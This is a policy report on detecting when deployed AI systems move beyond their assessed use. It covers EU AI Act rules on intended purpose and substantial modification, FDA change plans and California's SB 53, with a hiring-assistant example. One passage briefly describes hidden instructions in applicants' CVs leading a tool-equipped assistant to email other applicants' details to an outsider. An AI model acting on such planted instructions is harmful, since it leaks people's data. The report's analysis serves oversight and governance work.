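# Detecting when deployed AI systems drift beyond their assessed use

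## What counts as leaving the assessed use

Most AI systems are assessed before an organisation relies on them. The developer tests the system, a compliance team reviews it, or an outside body checks it against legal requirements. Each assessment covers a particular task, group of users and version of the software. Afterwards the system can change quickly as users find new things to do with it, suppliers update it remotely, and companies link it to other programs. It may end up doing something nobody assessed, under the same name and contract. The problem is most serious for narrow systems, which receive less scrutiny because they supposedly perform one limited task.

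### Model, system and deployment

People use "the AI" to mean several different things. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the line between a model and a system is often ambiguous. They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that joins the parts. The standing instructions a company writes for its chatbot therefore belong to the system, as does a database from which the chatbot retrieves documents. A small set of extra trained parameters that adapts a model to a task belongs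 to the model. The software around a model, such as prompts, memory and connections to other programs, is also called scaffolding.

A deployment is one system used in one organisation, with that organisation's staff, data, permissions and habits. Two employers can buy the same CV tool. If one employer's recruiters read the tool's summaries and the other's use them to sort applicants, the model and system are the same, but the two deployments have quite different risks.

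The EU's AI Act of 2024 names the main parties, and the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. "Developer" is a looser term that also covers the firm that trained the underlying model.

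An assessment covers only a stated combination of model, prompt, retrieved documents, connected software and workplace, because what a system does for its users depends on all of them. A model's test scores therefore do not automatically apply to every product built on it, nor do a product's scores apply to every workplace. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, and that the same input can produce different outputs at different times. The AI Act includes context in its central concept of intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including "the specific context and conditions of use".

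The assessed use is the purpose, users, setting and configuration for which somebody evaluated or classified a system. The assessed baseline is the recorded description and test results against which anyone can compare later changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, uses the idea of comparison with an assessed baseline. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw the initial assessment, because its scope determines how much reassessment others must do later. It also notes that general-purpose AI systems, which rest on a broadly capable model and can serve many purposes, generally have no such baseline. Nobody has assessed them for one purpose, so it is hard to say when they have moved beyond their assessed use.

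### A hiring assistant changes four times

Suppose a vendor sells a hiring assistant built on another firm's language model. In the assessed use, the assistant writes a one-page summary of each CV for recruiters, who then judge the candidates themselves. It runs on a named version of the model and has no access to other software. The assessed baseline consists of that description and a set of test results, such as how often summaries left out or invented qualifications.

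Even this starting point involves a judgement. The AI Act treats recruitment systems as high-risk and imposes stricter requirements on them, but providers may exempt a system themselves ("self-classification") if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories as exempt, and scoring suitability as high-risk. None of the Commission's online recruitment examples covers a tool that writes summaries. The closest exempt example organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search. A summary also selects what a recruiter will see, so an authority might well disagree with the vendor. The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the rules for this category apply only from 2 December 2027.

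The recruiters make the first change when a vacancy draws four hundred applications and one of them asks the assistant for the five strongest candidates. The software is the same, but its purpose has changed from describing candidates to evaluating them. The change may be gradual. A recruiter asks for summaries, then for summaries that mention fit with the job description, then for a comparison of two people, and eventually for a shortlist. The European Commission describes analysis and filtering as a continuum, and counts a tool as evaluating candidates if it appreciably influences the process, even where a person makes the final decision. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which HR staff use a general-purpose assistant to summarise CVs and some of them also draw up systematic comparisons, and finds the legal position unclear. The gap in the evidence is clearer, because the vendor tested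 for omissions and inventions in summaries, and those results do not show whether a ranking pushes women or disabled applicants down the list.

Next, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. This changes a component, even if every recruiter keeps making the same requests, and the baseline test results no longer describe the system in use. The new model may well be better on average but worse for some group of applicants; CERRE gives a similar warning even about routine retraining on recent applications. EU law uses the term "substantial modification" for an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Whether a new model counts as one depends partly on whether the provider foresaw the change in the original assessment. Other components can matter as much as the model. CERRE's list includes system prompts, data sources, output filters, safety thresholds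 and the arrangements for human oversight. For example, a rewritten system prompt could turn a summariser into a scorer without any change to the model's trained parameters.

The company then gives the assistant tools for email and calendars. Tools are functions that an AI system can call to read from or act on other software. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) divides them into tools for perception, reasoning and action. Looking up free slots in a calendar is perception, while sending an invitation is action. In Stein's account, tools determine what a system can do, and configuration determines how much it does without asking.

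That distinction helps show when the hiring assistant has become an agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps with tools and little human approval. The AI Act does not define the word. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses five features: an agent breaks a goal into tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. The hiring assistant has some of these features if a recruiter approves every message, and most or all of them if it reads applications, picks times and writes to candidates on its own.

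Assessing functions one at a time can miss what a system does when it has access to several tools. The European Commission's examples of exempt systems include one that schedules interviews through calendar tools and one that sends acknowledgement emails. A summariser might also be exempt. But an assistant that summarises applications, chooses whom to invite and sends the invitations is selecting candidates. The Commission would assess such a combination as a single system if the joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and would do the same for agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

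The assistant also has a security problem that the summariser barely had. CVs come from strangers, who can hide instructions to the software in the text. Stein observes that an agent can act on malicious instructions only when it has tools. A hidden instruction could already distort a summary before the change, but now it might cause the assistant to email other applicants' details to an outsider, even if the company only ever asks it to summarise and schedule.

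Finally, another agent starts calling the assistant. For example, the company might buy a staffing agent from a second vendor, which sends batches of CVs to the hiring assistant and uses the summaries to decide whom to reject. The assistant is doing its original task again, but its user is now a piece of software. The recruiters who were supposed to judge the candidates themselves are no longer involved, although the assessment was based on their being there. CERRE considers agents that contribute to high-risk purposes without any operator having deployed them for those purposes. It concludes that the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose suits these agents badly, because the rule depends on someone having made a deliberate choice. The Act's drafters partly foresaw such connections, since their definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes use that results from interaction with other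 AI systems.

### Who could see the changes

The table assumes that the vendor runs the assistant on its own servers. If the employer ran it in-house, the vendor would see less.

| Event | What changed | Developer | Deployer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rank candidates | Purpose | The vendor, if it examines the content of requests | The recruiters know; their managers may not | Only through a complaint or an inspection |
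| Vendor replaces the model | Component | The vendor knows; the model's developer may see only that a customer has switched versions | Only from a notice or a visible difference in the summaries | Only if the vendor reports it |
| Assistant gets email and calendar access | Access | The vendor, if it supplies the connection or the tool calls pass through its servers | Whoever grants the permissions knows | Only if someone reports it or an inspector asks |
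| Another agent calls the assistant | Connection | The vendor sees requests, perhaps without knowing what sent them or what happens to the answers | Technical staff may know; recruiters may not | Only if someone reports it or an inspector asks |

No single party has a good view of all four. The deployer comes closest, but the recruiter who asks for a shortlist, the administrator who connects the calendar and the lawyer who keeps the original assessment may never share what they know. CERRE judges that a provider serving many customers through a programming interface may find it difficult or impossible to monitor every downstream use, and that even a provider with few customers may have little idea how they use its system. The AI Act does not appear to oblige a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider. Regulators and researchers see even less. For example, they can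 count public downloads of a calendar connector without learning whether this employer's assistant ever calls it.

### Drift in use and drift in data

In machine learning, "drift" usually means statistical drift, or data drift. This occurs when the data a system receives come to differ from the data its developer trained or tested it on, while the system's purpose stays the same. Rao and colleagues list tracking drift and detecting unexpected consequences in new or changing contexts as separate reasons for monitoring. Data drift and departure from the assessed use can happen together or separately.

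The hiring assistant could experience data drift without any drift in use. If applicants began to write their CVs with chatbots, the documents could grow longer and more alike, and the summaries could get worse at picking out what distinguishes one person from another. The recruiters would still be reading summaries one candidate at a time, as the assessment assumed. CERRE gives a more serious example, a stylised hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates patients' surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to set the threshold at which it raises an alarm after the operation. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it on newer patients under a change plan, which is a list of changes approved in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives risk scores with a different distribution and may perform worse, although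 nobody has altered it or put it to a new purpose.

When the recruiters began ranking candidates, the system's use drifted without any data drift. The CVs still came from the same kinds of applicants, so a monitor that compared this month's CVs with the test sample would have found nothing unusual. A monitor that also checked the recruiters' typed instructions might have caught the change, because instructions are inputs too in a chat-style system. But it would still miss the change if the recruiters pasted ordinary summaries into a spreadsheet and scored the candidates there.

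A change in use sometimes changes the data too. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer takes a system assessed for ranking outside applicants to entry-level jobs and uses it to evaluate its own employees for promotion, feeding it performance reviews and attendance records that nobody had trained or validated it on. The remedies still differ. Data drift calls for a new test of the same task and perhaps some retraining. When the use has drifted, repeating the old test helps little, since the hiring assistant could pass it perfectly and still be unfit to rank people.

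People disagree about which of the four changes to the hiring assistant should trigger a new assessment. If the trigger is a change of declared purpose, the vendor and the employer must act once ranking becomes part of the assistant's purpose, while email access matters only if it serves a new purpose. If the trigger is a change in what the system can do or access, the new model and the email access call for reassessment even if every recruiter still wants only summaries. People also disagree about who should watch for the trigger. Developers often hold the usage records but may have to pay for any reassessment they find necessary, while outsiders are more independent but see far less. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues still list who should monitor and when among the field's open questions.

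## The case for setting the boundary by declared purpose

Under EU product-safety law, a manufacturer declares what a product is for and shows that it is safe for that use. A ladder maker, for example, states the load a ladder will bear, tests it at that load, and has to reassess it before selling it for heavier loads. The AI Act extends this approach to AI systems. The provider's declared purpose largely determines whether a system counts as high-risk, what the provider has to test, and which later changes call for a new assessment.

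The main advantage of a declared purpose is that somebody can test the system against it. Nobody can test a language model on everything people might ask of it, but a vendor that declares "one-page summaries of CVs for recruiters" can decide in advance what error rate is too high, collect a few hundred CVs, count the qualifications the summaries leave out, and compare the error rates for men and women.

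A declared purpose also helps keep costs in proportion to risk. The same model may correct a newsletter's grammar in one office and help sort asylum claims in another. Annex III of the AI Act lists eight broad areas, such as employment and migration, and the European Commission stresses that only the specific uses listed within them are high-risk. If every gain in capability triggered a reassessment, the newsletter office would face one whenever the model improved. CERRE warns that reading "substantial modification" too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series containing this warning, and such companies would have to pay for frequent reassessments. The concern is still reasonable, because a vendor that needs a new assessment for every security patch has a reason to delay the patch.

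Declaring a purpose also creates a written record. Suppose a rejected applicant complains about the hiring assistant. An authority can read the vendor's instructions, brochures and test report, find out what the recruiters did with the tool, and decide whether they went beyond its assessed use. If the vendor kept to its declaration and the employer did not, the authority can hold the employer to account. Without a record, the vendor and the employer could each describe the original purpose afterwards in whatever way suited them.

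### From a declared purpose to a new assessment

The AI Act's rules start from the definition of intended purpose in Article 3(12). Because the definition covers sales material as well as instructions and technical documents, a vendor cannot tell the authorities that a system only summarises and then sell it to customers as a way to find the best candidates. The European Commission expects providers to describe the intended uses and functions unambiguously. They must do so before release, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. Adding a human reviewer does not change what the system is for, although the reviewer's role may help a provider show that the system qualifies for an exemption.

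The definition also limits the vendor's responsibility, because it excludes reasonably foreseeable misuse from the intended purpose. If the vendor's materials consistently restrict the hiring assistant to summaries but recruiters use it to rank candidates, that use does not make the vendor's product high-risk. Responsibility may instead pass to the employer under Article 25.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its assessed purpose. A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. After a substantial modification, the system legally counts as new and needs a new conformity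 assessment. The provider can reuse some of its earlier work because, as CERRE explains, the Commission's general guide to product rules lets a manufacturer keep the tests and documents for anything the change has not affected.

The EU's approach therefore covers more technical change than the phrase "declared purpose" suggests. If the vendor of a high-risk ranking tool switches to a new model that is less accurate for disabled applicants, the change may affect compliance even though the purpose is the same. CERRE gives another example, in which a system gains outside tools and greater autonomy. The purpose still matters in these cases because a provider can't judge whether a system is accurate enough without knowing what task it is for.

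A system outside the high-risk category lacks this safeguard. It does not have to meet the high-risk requirements, so a change cannot affect its compliance with them. The vendor of an exempt CV summariser could replace the model, connect it to email and let it act with less human approval, and none of this would in itself count as a substantial modification. The changes would matter only if they gave the system a high-risk purpose or made it lose the exemption. This gap is serious because exempt systems also received the least initial scrutiny.

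Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documents. For example, the vendor of a ranking tool might state that the tool will learn from recruiters' corrections and that its error rate must stay below a fixed limit. If the rate rises above that limit, the exception no longer applies. Planning can also benefit providers of systems that do not learn after release, since the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) only covers changes that the provider did not foresee or plan.

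Article 25(1) applies when somebody other than the original provider makes the change. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

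CERRE illustrates the last situation with a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the purpose it has chosen, even though it has not altered the model.

The original provider then ceases to be the provider of that system but must help its successor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specified what this help involves: the original provider must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Authorities can fine those who fail to cooperate. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified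 that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Before the regulation was adopted, CERRE questioned what form such a restriction should take and whether technical safeguards must back it up. It also noted that component suppliers have a separate duty to help the makers of high-risk systems, with no equivalent exemption. The July amendments did not settle these points.

Even with a written purpose, some ordinary changes are hard to classify. In one version of CERRE's retailer example, the company extends its ranking system from entry-level jobs to all its vacancies. In another, HR staff change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off, using settings the vendor supplied. CERRE thinks that moving from one listed high-risk use to another is probably a substantial change, but finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use. An authority can learn little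 about how well the system ranks accountants from an assessment of entry-level retail applicants, although "recruitment" describes both uses.

### When the rules apply

Most of these rules do not yet apply. The European Union's July regulation postponed the parts of the AI Act that classify systems as high-risk, set requirements for them and place duties on providers and deployers. For the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

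If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies only once the system's design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt while the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives vendors a reason to release systems early and then avoid major improvements. Because it depends on design, it is also unclear whether the exemption still holds when an employer gives an unchanged old system a new high-risk purpose.

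One reason the EU gave for the delay was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. A provider can already use its system's declared purpose to decide what to test, but it has little official guidance on how to test it.

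### Broad marketing and linked systems

Under a rule based on declared purpose, the provider of a very capable assistant could advertise it for everything, forbid high-risk uses in its terms of service, and leave customers to carry the risk. Paragraph 12 of the general principles in the European Commission's draft guidelines addresses this. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, making it high-risk from the start. Under the draft, this applies particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given the system's capabilities.

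A disclaimer alone does not rule out a use that the provider's overall presentation, examples or positioning of the product in effect provides for or promotes. Any limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all of the provider's materials. Suppose the vendor of the hiring assistant writes "for summaries only" in its contract, but its website shows a recruiter using the product to choose the top five of four hundred applicants. Under paragraph 12, the website could make the contract's restriction ineffective.

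This makes the declared-purpose view more convincing, because a provider can no longer choose its legal category with one sentence. It also complicates the boundary, because an authority would have to look at what a system can do as well as what its provider has written, so capability enters the assessment indirectly. The burden on providers could also be large. The provider of a general office assistant would have to either restrict its marketing consistently or meet the high-risk requirements for uses that most of its customers will never try.

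The drafts are also meant to stop providers from splitting one high-risk system into several harmless-looking pieces. The European Commission would assess linked systems as one, so a module would lose its exemption if the combined system influenced key aspects of a decision. Procedural or preparatory functions could remain exempt if they were genuinely separable and did not structure or feed outputs that materially influenced an individual case.

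The same principle covers agents only if their linked actions serve an intended high-risk purpose. It may therefore miss the agents that worry CERRE, which take on high-risk work that nobody deployed them to do. The drafts also do not specify who the provider is when a customer combines products from several vendors.

The European Commission published these drafts on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of the year. As of early December, the final version does not appear to have come out. The separate guidelines that the Commission is preparing on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain (the companies that build, supply and adapt a system) also appear to be unpublished. For now, companies have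 to work from the Act itself and a non-binding draft.

### Change plans for medical devices

US medical device regulation has a more developed way for providers to plan changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and manufacturers normally need a further review for significant changes. This works badly for AI software, which a manufacturer may want to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

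In the plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update, and fixes the pass mark before testing. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will control the risks. If a modified version fails the tests, the manufacturer should not release it. The FDA also expects the changes to keep the device within its intended use.

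In one of the FDA's worked examples, software analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Under its plan, the manufacturer may extend the software to additional smartphone cameras if they meet the stated specifications and the software performs well enough with them. The manufacturer may not use the plan to release a version for patients, which needs a new review because the users and the purpose are different. The analysis might be just as accurate, but a patient cannot check the result against clinical training and might decide not to see a doctor.

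The example supports the declared-purpose view quite well, because the manufacturer can improve its product without asking permission each time, within limits the FDA has agreed in writing. But skin-lesion software is an easy case. Its developers can compare its results with biopsies, whereas recruiters may disagree about what a good CV summary should include. Its manufacturer may also control the model. The vendor of the hiring assistant rents a model from another company and cannot describe the next version before that company has built it. In a plan, the vendor could at most promise to run the same tests before switching.

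### One planned update in a hospital

Even a good change plan can fail when systems depend on each other. In CERRE's hospital example, four systems have each passed their own assessment, but a planned update to the surgical risk scores can disrupt the ward's alarm system and can also affect the other two. The alarm system sets tighter thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, so that staff do not face constant false alarms. Another system suggests anaesthetic doses and is more cautious with patients rated high-risk. The fourth helps to allocate intensive-care beds, partly from the alarm system's estimate of how likely a patient is to get worse.

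A fit 80-year-old's score might fall from high to moderate after the update, and the new score would be a better estimate of her risk. But the anaesthesia system may then suggest a less cautious dose, the ward system would give her a looser alarm threshold, and the bed system may be less likely to reserve an intensive care place for her. Developers validated the dosing and alarm systems with the old scores. In CERRE's account, both may now be working outside the range of inputs they were validated for, and errors can spread from one system to the next.

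It is hard to say who should have asked for a new assessment. The risk system's provider followed its plan, the other three providers changed nothing, and the hospital kept using every system for its declared purpose. The update alone probably does not count as a substantial modification. The Commission's idea of assessing linked systems as a whole does not settle who was responsible either, because it concerns whether a combination is high-risk, and all four systems already are.

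CERRE says two existing parts of the Act may help: the written agreements between the makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, and providers' duty to monitor their systems after release. It also recommends that the EU's AI Office issue guidance on how to locate a modification in a chain of systems and divide responsibility for it.

A defender of declared purposes could reasonably reply that the intended purpose includes the conditions of use, so the ward system's provider could state which version of the risk score its system accepts and what statistical distribution the scores should have. A recalibration would then take the ward system outside its stated conditions, even though nobody had changed the ward system itself. This would work only if the risk system's provider announced the update and somebody at the hospital compared it with the other systems' documents. CERRE finds the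 Act largely silent on how companies in the chain should notify each other of changes. The hospital case is a thought experiment, so it cannot show how often such failures happen, but it suggests that separate assessments are not enough without a duty to report changes.

### Small updates that add up

A system can also change a lot through small updates. Suppose the hiring assistant left out an important qualification in 2% of summaries when the vendor first tested it, and the vendor set a limit of 4%. Five updates each add half a percentage point, which seems unimportant each time but brings the error rate to 4.5%. The vendor will notice the problem at the fifth update if it compares every release with the original test, but may never notice it if it compares each release only with the one before.

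The legal definition suggests comparing an updated system with the original assessment, so in principle the law already uses the right comparison. But the provider has to decide whether each update needs a full comparison or counts as routine maintenance. CERRE thinks that routine changes should normally stay outside the rules on substantial modification, but accepts that this leniency could leave those rules with little effect. To guard against this, it suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessment of whether small updates have together become substantial. It does not propose an interval, and it notes that the check would add to compliance costs.

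The proposal fits the declared-purpose view well because it keeps the original record as the standard of comparison and spares companies a full assessment after each update. It would be more useful if the reviewer also looked at how people were using the system. When recruiters gradually move from summaries to shortlists, no software release prompts a check, but an annual review might catch the change. However, a year is a long time for a hiring tool that processes thousands of applications, so a periodic review could only supplement other triggers.

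It can be unclear when an update has taken place. Providers often give a random group of users a new version and compare the results with the current one. CERRE observes that this could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, and only deployment could trigger a new assessment. If a provider could label any trial as research, some people would be subject to an altered high-risk system before anyone had assessed the change. But providers would lose one of their best ways of finding problems before a full release if every trial counted as deployment.

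To make individual decisions more predictable, CERRE also recommends that the AI Office publish general criteria, a typology of changes, and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial. EU guidance on medical software already includes such examples and a flowchart. Draft guidance under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, uses factors such as whether an update enables new kinds of attack or makes a known risk more likely. Such lists would help engineers who have to decide quickly about a release, but they would need regular revision as the technology changed.

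### Systems with no assessed baseline

General-purpose systems are the hardest case for the declared-purpose view because they usually have no assessed purpose to compare current use with. CERRE gives the example of university teachers who use a general assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark students' answers by hand using those solutions. Evaluating students is a high-risk use under the Act, but it is unclear whether drafting these materials is closely enough connected to evaluation to count.

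If a loose connection to marking is enough, a few teachers' habits could turn a university into the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties of a company that sells one. CERRE warns that this would happen to many deployers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate rules. But if only a close connection counts, an assistant that nobody has assessed for that purpose could shape thousands of marks. An error in one sample solution could affect every student who took the exam, even with a human marker.

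Paragraph 12 of the Commission's drafts would put more responsibility on the assistant's provider if the provider had marketed the assistant for all kinds of work. The provider would then have to assess it, which would create a baseline. But a provider that consistently excluded high-risk uses could still avoid that duty, and the question would return to the university.

CERRE recommends that official guidance explain when the use of a general-purpose system becomes high-risk, including when staff drift into such a use without deciding to. It says this should depend on how much the system contributes to the wider process, but sets no threshold. A university could create its own baseline by writing down what staff may use the assistant for and testing it on those tasks, but the Act's rules on modification do not require one for a system outside the high-risk category.

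### Agents whose behaviour changes in use

An agent's behaviour can change without an update or a new purpose. It may store memories, learn from examples in its current task, or adjust its plans after seeing the results of earlier actions. Suppose a hiring agent remembers which applicants recruiters chose to interview and gradually starts to favour similar applicants. Its instructions still describe it as a tool for selecting suitable candidates, and its developer has not released a new version, but it now judges applicants differently than it did when the developer tested it.

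Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift and place it on the boundary between adaptation the provider anticipated and substantial modification. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. This is plausible partly because a provider can rely on the Act's exception for planned changes only if it can show that the system has stayed within limits set in advance. A provider that cannot reconstruct how the agent's behaviour has changed cannot show this, and will also struggle to prove that the agent is still accurate and under effective human oversight.

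The argument applies only to untraceable drift, so it does not rule out every agent that learns. A provider that records the hiring agent's memories and actions, and regularly repeats the original tests, might be able to show that the agent has stayed within its limits. The argument is also a legal one, and does not establish how many agents drift in this way. The requirements will not apply to a recruitment agent until December 2027 at the earliest. Still, the conclusion is awkward for the declared-purpose view, because a provider can describe an agent's purpose perfectly and still be unable to show that the agent complies.

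Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They say the rules that apply to an agent depend on its field, the kinds of action it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A statement of purpose may cover the field well enough, but someone has to examine the agent's tools and permissions to find out what it can do and whom it can affect.

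## The case for setting the boundary by capability and access

A general-purpose assistant can draft a contract, rank job applicants or write code, whether or not its provider advertises those uses. Because it has no single purpose to depart from, some people argue that reassessment should depend on capability, meaning what a system can do when somebody uses it well, and on access, meaning what data it can read and what software it can act on.

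The main argument is that a declared purpose does not limit what software can do. A hidden instruction in a CV, for example, can cause a leak only if the assistant can send messages, whatever its official purpose. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that people managing the risks of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, must look beyond intended uses. They point out that most AI risk standards predate frontier systems and address narrow ones. They also point out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on context, prompting, connected tools and the other systems it interacts with.

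Capabilities can also grow after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps. A test at release may therefore understate what people can do with the same model six months later.

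A boundary set by capability and access is also more practical, because changes in either usually have a date. The administrator who connects the calendar leaves a log entry, and the vendor knows when it switched models, whereas nobody records when a recruiter starts treating summaries as scores.

The Commission's draft guidelines give a broadly marketed system a legal purpose, as defenders of declared purposes can point out. But that purpose includes every high-risk use the provider has not excluded, so it is too broad to help a tester much.

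### When a modified model gets a new provider

The AI Act already classifies models by what they can do. It defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider places it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test, which a model meets if it took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic calculations) to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even if its developer used ten times that much computing power to train it.

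The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced ones. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and cannot get the model removed from the group by pointing to its safeguards. The vendor of a hiring tool, by contrast, can often keep the tool out of the high-risk category by consistently limiting what it is for.

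Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if there is "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

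This threshold is very high. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). The guidelines include a common approximation for training compute, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A vendor that trains the model further on 100 million tokens of past applications uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and would need 50,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

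The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Even then, most only have to document the modification and the new training data, and apply a copyright policy to that data. But a company that meets the criterion by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the full safety duties.

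By contrast, however much the original developer trains a model after the initial large training run, the European Commission treats the result as the same model. The developer must keep the documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, assess the risks continuously, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions. The developer therefore has to decide which changes call for another full evaluation.

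### Evaluation triggers in the EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, partly answers this. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter briefing, counted 29 signatories in February, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, describes two levels of testing. At the lighter level, signatories run evaluations such as automated tests at "appropriate trigger points". They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model uses to answer, or its "affordances", which include the tools it can use.

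Signatories to the Code must complete a full risk assessment before release and repeat it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". They also include a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems, serious incidents, and developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests. Signatories that make a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

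This is the closest of the rules now in operation to the capability-and-access view, because new tools can trigger a full assessment without further training. However, the signatory judges whether a change is material, and the chapter focuses on severe risks such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. An employer that connects a hiring assistant to its calendars would hardly affect those risks. The change matters for applicants' privacy and for who gets an interview, but the chapter is not designed to address those concerns.

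The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions fail.

### California's rule on modified models

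California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute the developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

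The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report. One company could count a new set of tools as substantial, while another could count only further training. This approach is flexible, and outsiders can at least check a company's conduct against its own published test. But the company has an interest in choosing a test that its modifications will seldom meet. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they need not explain their test.

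### What the companies' own frameworks count

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will apply. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ in how they treat changes after release.

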